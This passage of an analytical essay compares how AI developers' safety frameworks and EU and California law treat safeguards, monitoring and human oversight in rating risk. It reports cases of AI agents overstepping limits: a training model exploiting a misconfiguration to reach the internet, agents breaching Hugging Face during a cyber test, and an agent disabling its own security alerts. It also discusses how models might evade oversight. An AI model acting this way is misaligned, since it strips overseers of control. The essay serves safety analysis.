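Regulators therefore have to rely on calculations and on judgements about which tests are realistic. In a 2011 article, Downer gives the example of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had assumed that a crack would stop at the next reinforcement and let the pressure out safely. Instead, many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a reasonable belief about the technology turns out to be false.

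In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that airliners have become very safe because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from decades of crashes. A new kind of system has no such record, so even if an assessor is right to assign one of its safeguards a very low failure rate, nobody can check the figure in advance. Bridges and colleagues demand a plant's own records, which partly addresses this problem because records can support a failure rate of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 much sooner than a rate of 1 in a billion.

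### Whether an assessment can be wrong

Cold rubber springs back more slowly whatever anyone calls it, so it would be absurd to say that the managers who approved the Challenger launch could not have been mistaken. Yet this may seem to follow if a hazard depends on an observer who connects an object to a harm, because the managers would only have made a different connection.

Lake Nyos in Cameroon is an even clearer example, because no organisation had classified it as safe. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from the lake and killed 1,700 people in the surrounding villages as they slept. Wisner and colleagues, who usually stress social causes, accept that this disaster was mostly natural and that rich and poor suffered alike. The villagers hadn't drawn a relationship of risk between the lake and their lives. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, whose definition of risk Boholm and Corvellec quote,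 would say that they were still at risk, because something of human value was at stake and the outcome was uncertain.

Boholm and Corvellec can accept this. Their theory is about how people come to identify something as a risk, and they insist that a relationship of risk must be causal, not just a matter of two things being close together or of one being convenient to blame. An observer who draws such a relationship therefore makes a claim that evidence can support or refute. For example, the judgement that the joint would seal on a freezing morning came out of a social process, but it was still false.

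Some harms do depend on what people think. A broken leg is an injury in any culture, but the customers' loss of privacy is a harm largely because they care who reads their records. The railway planners counted damage to trust between partners as a consequence, and that damage is hard to describe without mentioning attitudes. An assessor can be wrong about these harms too, for example by assuming, without asking them, that customers don't mind.

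It is harder to say what is wrong with a list that leaves somebody out when all its entries are true. Every statement in the coding agent's register could be accurate even if the register never mentioned the customers. Leaving them out may be a mistake about who ought to count, which no test of the agent would reveal.

### What an assessor should record

Three additions to a hazard entry would make such choices easier to see. For the coding agent they might read:

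- **Who could come to harm:** the company, and customers whose records are on the servers. Small customers without copies of their own data would find it hardest to recover.
- **Who defined the hazard:** the infrastructure team, without asking customers. The original limit was that the agent should never read customer records. The team has since relaxed it twice, for reasons given here.
- **Whose oversight the rating assumes:** the colleague on call, who sees the monitor's alerts and can suspend the credentials. The engineer who reviews code sees none of the agent's commands.

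The first line adds vulnerability, which a test of the model would miss. The second partly guards against the drift that Vaughan described. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, objected that NASA had treated an O-ring burned a third of the way to failure as having a safety factor of three, when the design had called for no burning. Writing the original limit next to every later one makes such reasoning easier to catch, much as MIL-STD-882E keeps the initial risk on record.

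The company can't consult everyone the agent might affect, and the railway planners were right that a list has to stop somewhere, but the company can at least record who decided where to stop. The last line is the easiest to check because it names particular people. Somebody can ask the colleague on call whether he knows that the rating depends on him, and what he would do if an alert came in at three on a Sunday morning.

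## What AI developers' frameworks assume about safeguards

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish frameworks that commit them to test for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards when a model has them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with capability thresholds that ignore most safeguards. These thresholds resemble the first two entries in the coding agent's register, one for the model's skill and one that gives no credit for isolation, monitoring or review. The developers count safeguards afterwards, when they decide whether to release the model.

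In practice, the first step also involves safeguards. Some thresholds make no sense without them, and a developer may need them just to run the tests.

### From inherent to residual risk at Google

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. In April 2026, Google's AI lab updated a post (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could do significant but not severe harm.

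Google then follows five steps:

1. Identify risks from the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances.
2. Assess inherent risk by testing whether the model has reached a level.
3. Apply mitigations. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering, and others, such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, limit what people or the model can do in use.
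4. Assess residual risk, considering how well the mitigations work, how someone might get round them, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse.
5. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a Critical level, Google also needs a safety case.

The second step produces less than its name suggests, because Google mostly checks what the model can do. It considered severity earlier, when it set the level. With $C(m)$ for the capability that testing finds and $C^*$ for the level, and leaving the protection of weights aside, the rule for releasing a model is roughly

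$$\text{accept} \iff C(m) < C^* \ \text{ or } \ R(m, d, S) \le R_{\text{tolerable}}$$

A model just short of the level passes on the first condition, regardless of its safeguards. Google sets earlier alert thresholds, so it should notice when a model gets close. A chemical company can work out how much protection it needs by dividing its unprotected risk by its tolerable risk. Google's framework gives no figure for $R_{\text{tolerable}}$, so Google learns only that it needs some protection. Google also concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

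Google also tests the model with added computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, to approximate the systems people will probably build with it. In the notation for the coding agent, the tests include a plausible $d$ and leave out $S$. That seems right for a company that can't know who will deploy its model, but the result then depends on how well its testers anticipate what people will build.

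Google is less strict about safeguards that other people provide. It recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model that has reached the cyber level, partly because, if someone stole the weights, defenders might automate their own protection and society might adapt. It reasons similarly about social defences against manipulation. Google doesn't control these defences and some may not exist yet, so relying on them means relying on others to build them.

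### Where Google's separation gives way

Google's glossary defines residual risk as what remains after "all planned mitigation strategies have been implemented". Taken literally, this lets an assessor credit a monitor that engineers haven't finished building. Google's procedure is stricter, because Google tests its mitigations and a governance body reviews the residual risk before an external release. Still, Srivastava allows credit only for controls that somebody has tested, and Bridges and colleagues want a plant's own records. Google could answer most of this objection by checking on release day that the safeguards it is running are the ones it assessed.

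A footnote in Google's framework allows the company to skip the capability assessment for some low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers, when the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability level. The assessor assumes the model has reached that level and relies on the small number of users to limit the risk. IEC 61508 allows engineers a similar shortcut. But a capability level marks only a minimum, and a model might be far beyond it. Access limits that would contain a model at the threshold might not contain one that could break into the testers' computers.

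Google also counts on some safeguards without assessing them separately. It considers background checks and access restrictions effective against the risk that its own employees will misuse a model, so for dangerous misuse capabilities it requires a residual risk assessment only before external release. A company without these safeguards couldn't rely on the same conclusion, even if it ran the same model.

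The separation is harder to maintain for the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. A model reaches this level when its situational awareness and stealth together mean that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control "absent additional mitigations". Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of the model's deployment, and stealth is the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms".

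A model's stealth depends on the oversight it faces. Suppose that basic oversight at first means a program that scans commands for suspicious words, and that Google later replaces it with an AI model that reads every command in context. A model that could get past the first might be caught by the second, and it would then fall below the level without having changed. The word "additional" also implies that some oversight is already in place when Google makes the judgement.

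The definition has to refer to oversight, because a model can't circumvent oversight that doesn't exist. But Google could list which mechanisms count as basic and use the same list for every model, which would at least let assessors compare models. Later in the process, Google may still accept a model at this level because it is very unlikely to have the relevant propensities.

A model reaches one of the levels for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model that nobody uses can't reach this level, however capable it is. Under Guide 51, this level looks more like an event than a source of harm. The next level up is defined by capability, specifically whether a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

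### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High capability significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes, while a Critical one opens a new kind of route.

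For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new forms of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

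The two ratings lead to different duties:

| Rating | Before OpenAI releases the model | While OpenAI is still developing it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Appropriate security controls |
| Critical | The same | Safeguards as well, even if OpenAI never plans a release |

Many safety rules assume that a product can do little harm before it leaves the factory. OpenAI drops that assumption for models rated Critical. In cybersecurity, it partly drops it for models rated High as well. Before large-scale internal use of those models, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer didn't intend.

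These thresholds define the hazard as a skill and don't mention oversight, but OpenAI's reasons for them describe a company losing control of its own systems. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled enough to get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. It also reasons that with Critical self-improvement, capabilities might grow faster than current oversight could handle.

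OpenAI also considers recovery when choosing which areas to track. One of its five criteria requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. If a good vaccine already made it easy to recover from some attack, OpenAI could have less reason to track the skill behind it. Srivastava would object to counting recovery this early.

### A Critical rating that stayed in place

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies the model, released as GPT-6 Astra, as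 the first to receive that rating.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built one attack that escaped a browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and another that took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

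OpenAI produced the published V8 results with access to Daybreak Blue, a programme for people doing defensive security work. Ordinary users would get Astra's default settings, which are more restricted. The results therefore reflect what the model could do more than what most customers could get it to do.

Astra's safeguards were also stronger than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Programs called classifiers sort acceptable requests from dangerous ones, and a monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop activity that looks unauthorised. At first, only a small group of testers was to get the most advanced cyber capabilities.

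OpenAI judged that these measures sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm and allowed the release, but it kept the Critical rating, much as engineers using MIL-STD-882E keep the initial risk on record. If OpenAI had combined skill and refusals into one score, Astra might have looked no more dangerous than Sol, because Astra was much better at attacks but also refused more requests to help with them. With a separate rating, anyone who later wants to relax the refusals can see how capable the model is at attacks without them.

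The refusals can't support the release by themselves. Suppose each attempt to trick the model has an 8.5% chance of getting past them, independently of the others. Someone who tries ten times then succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who gets past a refusal may still be blocked by the classifiers or lose their account. But the calculation shows why a developer needs evidence of how well these layers work together before counting them as reducing risk.

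Outsiders also can't easily tell what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, praises it for connecting tests and safeguards more clearly and for covering misalignment inside the company. But it mainly criticizes the sections on safeguards because they state no level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. If OpenAI had published a limit before testing Astra, like the one in Srivastava's refund example, outsiders could have judged the 91.5% result against it.

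The second version also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, the company paused much of its work on Astra but continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether those controls amounted to the missing standard, and on whether "cannot rule out" counted as reaching the threshold. It is safer to read "cannot rule out" as reaching the threshold, since a company could otherwise keep developing a model as long as its tests remained inconclusive.

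### Safeguards for training and testing

A developer that tests what a model can do without safeguards needs to safeguard the test environment itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. Astra wasn't involved. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but wasn't using them during the test.

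OpenAI announced changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin describes them as a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI uses milder wording, promising to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The practical changes had already begun, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards) for its latest models intended for release.

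Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the rule covers any use with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computation required for the activity it monitors.

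For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages staff from its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This is better than the coding agent's arrangement, in which the colleague on call may do nothing if he isn't sure. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an agent could keep working for an hour after monitoring first detected a problem, even if everyone meets their targets.

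In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, the company describes how it combines alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. It relies on different protections as a model moves through three stages:

- **Research:** containment comes first. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account, frontier models train without a live internet connection, behind sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers.
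- **Internal deployment:** employees may give a model access to the internet, company messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.
- **External deployment:** OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at the scale of public use.

The model may hardly change between the first two stages, but both $d$ and $S$ do. During research, the company could credit the model's isolation as a safeguard. Part of that isolation is lost when an employee connects the model to the internet, because the model needs the connection to be useful. An assessment that recorded only that OpenAI has safeguards would leave out these changes.

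Containment had already failed once under the new rules, on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The company has built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time it takes someone to notice a problem and give the order.

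Monitoring can also fail simply because an agent interprets an instruction too broadly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user asked it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the company's monitoring, and disabled the security alerts. Leveson would probably call this a flawed process model, since a reasonable instruction led the agent to remove part of its own supervision. No capability threshold would have caught it, because turning off alerts takes little skill.

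OpenAI acknowledges that when safeguards block an action, it learns less about how the model would have behaved without them. For Astra, it addressed this by running a simulation in which the safeguards monitored the model but did not intervene. Testers gave the model very hard or impossible tasks, with security systems within reach as tempting targets. Sol targeted those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The results are useful evidence of how the models tend to behave, but a model may act differently if it can tell that a situation is artificial.

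### From thresholds to arguments about overall risk

Anthropic at first tied capability to safeguards more directly than its competitors did. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The second, from October 2024, separated the capability thresholds from the safeguards they required. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons needed stronger security for its weights and stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic would write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges that this pairing parallels its own.

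The second version was close to the rule that chemical engineers follow, because Anthropic rated the hazard without safeguards and used that rating to determine which safeguards it had to apply. This required Anthropic to know whether a model had crossed the threshold, which was the policy's weakness. In May 2025 the company applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. The decision was cautious, but it meant that the hazard rating no longer determined the safeguards.

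Anthropic moved to Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, and kept them in version 3.4 that July. A threshold sets out which protections a model with a given skill needs. In a report on overall risk, Anthropic instead has to argue that its models are safe enough with the protections they have. It can count anything that lowers the risk, including the model's own character.

One example of such an argument is Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developer. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without someone noticing. Anthropic didn't consider these points sufficient, so it also examined particular routes to harm. The second point depends on both the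 model's skill and the quality of the people and systems monitoring it. An assessor who wanted to replace the monitoring would have to work out how much of the reassurance depended on it.

This approach covers failures that a list of skills leaves out, like the disabled alerts. But it makes it easier for a company to justify what it already does, since no threshold is set in advance for when safeguards fall short. Anthropic could get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping a rating of the risk without safeguards in each report, next to the overall judgement.

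In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. When the paper was published, OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

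OpenAI still supports thresholds, however. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports its later proposal that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would prioritise monitorability, how reliably monitoring can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Two equally skilled models could then be judged differently if people could follow the reasoning of only one.

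A single company may also define catastrophic risk in more than one way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, says that the Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. The same model could therefore need more attention under one framework than under the other.

### When control is part of the score

Another framework, apparently from the chip maker NVIDIA, scores each hazard from 1 to 64, based partly on how controllable or detectable it is. Multiplying three ratings, each from 1 to 4, would produce that range. Similarly, engineers using failure mode and effects analysis have long multiplied ratings for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect.

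Suppose a hazard gets the worst rating on all three factors, for a score of 64. If the company installs a monitor that makes the problem easy to detect, and that factor falls from 4 to 1, the score drops to 16. The system can do exactly what it could do before. A change in one factor can also hide a change in another:

$$2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32 \qquad\qquad 4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$$

On the left, a moderate hazard is hard to detect. On the right, a stronger model has doubled the first factor and better monitoring has halved the last. The total is the same, so a manager who saw only the total would miss that the company now depends much more on the monitor.

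### The frameworks compared

OpenAI appears twice below because its August rules for training work differently from its thresholds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to reassessing safeguards when new evidence emerges. Anthropic's earlier trigger combined capability growth with elapsed time, since six months of improvements in how people use a model can make it more dangerous without a new training run.

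| Framework | What the developer rates | Safeguards left out | Where oversight enters | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Capability against set levels, then residual risk | Google's mitigations, at the first step | In the definition of stealth | A material increase in capability; incidents and other findings after release |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Capability in three areas, then whether safeguards suffice | OpenAI's safeguards, when it sets the rating | In the reasons for the cyber and self-improvement thresholds | A new release within the framework's scope; new evidence about safeguards |
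| OpenAI, training rules from August 2026 | Whether training and testing can safely continue | None | As a condition for running capable models with tools | A serious alert; signs of a more dangerous capability |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Capability against thresholds that require safeguards | The safeguards that the threshold would require | In the required safeguards | A large gain in capability, or six months of better ways to use the model |
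| Anthropic, version 3 | Overall risk | None in the overall judgement | In the evidence for that judgement | A new Risk Report |

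## What laws and public standards for AI assume about oversight

AI developers choose which safeguards to leave out of their own risk ratings, but a legislature has to make that choice for everyone it regulates. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on its use, and safeguards matter after that classification. California's SB 53 includes the absence of human oversight in its definition of one kind of catastrophe. The voluntary standards let whoever applies them decide which safeguards to leave out.

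### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's current definition of risk, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is close to the one in Guide 51. Anyone applying this definition to a particular system would have to estimate the probability of harm, and therefore decide which safeguards to take into account.

The rules on high-risk status avoid that problem. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The intended purpose is whatever use the provider, usually the company that developed the system, describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. (Article 6(1) separately covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.)

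The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under Article 6(2), because it can't change what a system is for. In the notation used for the coding agent, high-risk status depends mainly on the deployment $d$, little on the model $m$, and not on the safeguards $S$. The coding agent is probably not high-risk, however good it is at intrusion, because maintaining a company's code isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

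When a law uses a list of purposes to decide which rules apply to an AI system, a provider knows those rules before it has built any safeguards and can't avoid them by promising to hire a reviewer. However, a dangerous system whose purpose isn't on the list avoids most of the rules.

When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to weigh how autonomously such systems act, whether a human can override them, how reversible the outcome is, and how well existing law already protects people. The EU therefore takes safeguards into account when it judges a whole category of systems, but not when it classifies a single product.

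### Bans with and without safeguards

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission notes that such a ban applies "irrespective of any safeguards".

A newer ban depends directly on safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has covered AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce this material. The provider also breaks the law if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. The capability alone doesn't make a system illegal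 to sell.

Two companies could therefore sell the same image model, and only the one without working filters would break the law. This is close to Leveson's view, since the law forbids a state of the whole system. The law also pushes providers to produce evidence, because its recitals (the explanatory text at the start) describe adequate measures as ones that demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. William Fry concludes that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show this.

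### The exception for minor tasks and completed decisions

Article 6(3) lets some systems on the Annex III list escape high-risk status. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into folders.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".
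- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing documents.

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission tries to keep safeguards out of the exception too. Under its draft, human involvement matters only as evidence of what task the system performs, and a provider can't make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This works well for most of the exception. For example, if a system only corrects the grammar in a report that a person has already written, the person's work is part of $d$.

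The rule about patterns in past decisions is harder to fit in. On the Commission's reading, someone may change a completed decision because of the system's findings, provided a person properly reviews the matter first. That review is meant to prevent harm, so it belongs in $S$, and a system can avoid high-risk status partly because of it.

The Commission's interpretation may still change. It published the draft on 19 May 2026, and according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, sixteen arbitral institutions warned that the draft could put duties on the wrong parties and obscure who is accountable for decisions made with AI. In November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), even a final version wouldn't be binding,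 because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Residual risk and human oversight

Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to identify its risks, take measures against them, and judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. These measures follow the same order as in machine design, starting with better design. The Act never defines "hazard", but a residual risk "associated with each hazard" makes sense only if a hazard still counts as a hazard after the provider has taken measures against it.

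Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The Swedish railway planners limited their hazard list similarly. Suppose recruiters are too busy to read the applications that a tool ranks low. The provider can't hire more recruiters, so it might leave this risk off its list. But it could warn employers, which probably brings the risk within Article 9.

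Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight is meant especially for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so it is a late layer of protection.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Because both checkers would be looking at the same photographs, a resemblance that misleads one could easily mislead the other.

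Providers may count oversight towards an acceptable residual risk, since Article 9 requires them to consider how the Act's requirements work in combination. They must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, and doesn't limit how much risk reduction a provider may attribute to an overseer. Chemical engineers following Bridges and colleagues would not attribute any risk reduction to a person until somebody had tested that person's response.

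### One hiring tool used in two ways

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and recruiters interview the top ten. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, and point 4(a) of Annex III covers this tool. The draft guidelines give an almost identical example in which recruiters can override the rankings. The tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

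This provider can't use the exception in Article 6(3). Ranking people is neither a narrow procedural task nor a preparatory one, and using personal data to score their suitability is almost certainly profiling.

A tool that only checks decisions recruiters have already made is still profiling if it ranks named applicants and flags that the recruiters rejected the one it ranked third. It stays high-risk even if a careful manager reviews everything it reports. The European Commission adds that a checking tool may compare a decision with earlier ones, but may not derive criteria from those earlier decisions and propose a new assessment.

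The provider would have to remove the ranking to qualify for the exception. The Commission's example of an exempt tool looks for bias and inconsistency in anonymised records of past hiring. It might report that one office rejected people with career breaks twice as often as the others. The tool also mustn't evaluate the recruiters, because that would be profiling them. The provider can't feed the results into a ranking tool for the next round of applicants either, since the Commission would treat the two tools as one high-risk system.

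| What the tool does | Rule that decides its status | Effect of human review on status | Evidence required about the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for recruiters | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 4(a) | None | The provider must document that the design allows effective oversight |
| Ranks named applicants again after the decisions | The profiling rule in Article 6(3) | None | The same |
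| Finds patterns in anonymised past decisions | Article 6(3)(c) | Needed if the findings could change a decision | The provider's written assessment, which authorities can check |

For the exempt tool, nobody has to show in advance that the review works. The provider assesses its own system, keeps a record and registers it in an EU database. In the draft guidelines, the record covers the tool's purpose, why that purpose is on the list, which part of the exception applies and why the tool doesn't profile anyone, but it doesn't include a test of the reviewers. Proper review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and should cover the evidence behind the original decision as well as the tool's findings.

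Authorities can investigate later, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it if it misclassified the tool to avoid those rules. They may well examine how the tool is used in practice, not just how it is documented. The Commission discusses a background-checking tool whose process formally includes human review, but whose risk scores in practice heavily influence which applicants advance. That tool is high-risk, although profiling alone would have made it so.

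Somewhat perversely, the Act requires the least evidence about human review in the one case where review can affect a system's status. This is defensible for a statistical audit that never affects a live decision. It is harder to defend for a tool whose alerts lead managers to reopen decisions, since a manager who accepts every alert has in effect let the tool decide. The employer could check for this by planting false alerts, much as the coding agent's company could test its reviewer.

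### Capabilities, propensities and affordances in the Code of Practice

A list of intended uses doesn't work for a general-purpose model, which has no settled use. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations is presumed capable enough to pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on the model. Safeguards don't affect that presumption, and the provider must then assess and reduce the risk.

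The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They look for each risk's sources in the model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances and other circumstances.

The last group includes the level of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. A weak safeguard can therefore be a source of risk under the Code, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* classes it only as a factor that makes harm more likely. Any description of loss of control must also mention oversight, because loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

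Signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers of risk. They define these tiers in terms of capabilities, and can add propensities or estimates of the risk itself. They leave a safety margin, partly because tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities and partly because people may get around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

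Combining a capability threshold with a judgement about the whole system seems reasonable, but it makes double counting easy. A provider could lower its risk estimate because people closely supervise the model, then lower it again by listing the same supervision as a mitigation.

The Code also uses "oversight" to mean supervising how a company manages risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign four kinds of responsibility within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could have an excellent risk committee and still leave its AI agents unmonitored at times.

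### When the EU rules apply

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), William Fry and the European Parliament, the main dates are now:

- **2 February 2025:** the original bans.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.
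- **2 December 2026:** the ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including the hiring tool.
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The rules generally apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that started selling the ranking tool in November 2027 might therefore avoid Articles 9 and 14 as long as it did not significantly change the design.

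Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026 the Act had only one such standard, on quality management. Following the Code of Practice doesn't give a provider that presumption.

### Harm without oversight in California and New York

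California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing at least one of the following:

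- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Help with a weapon fits the definition whether or not a person oversees the AI, but a cyberattack or crime fits only if it happens without oversight. Suppose the coding agent attacks another company's network and causes $2 billion in damage. The incident fits the definition if nobody was watching, but it may not if an engineer watched every command and let the attack continue, even though the damage is the same. The engineer's employer could still be liable under other laws.

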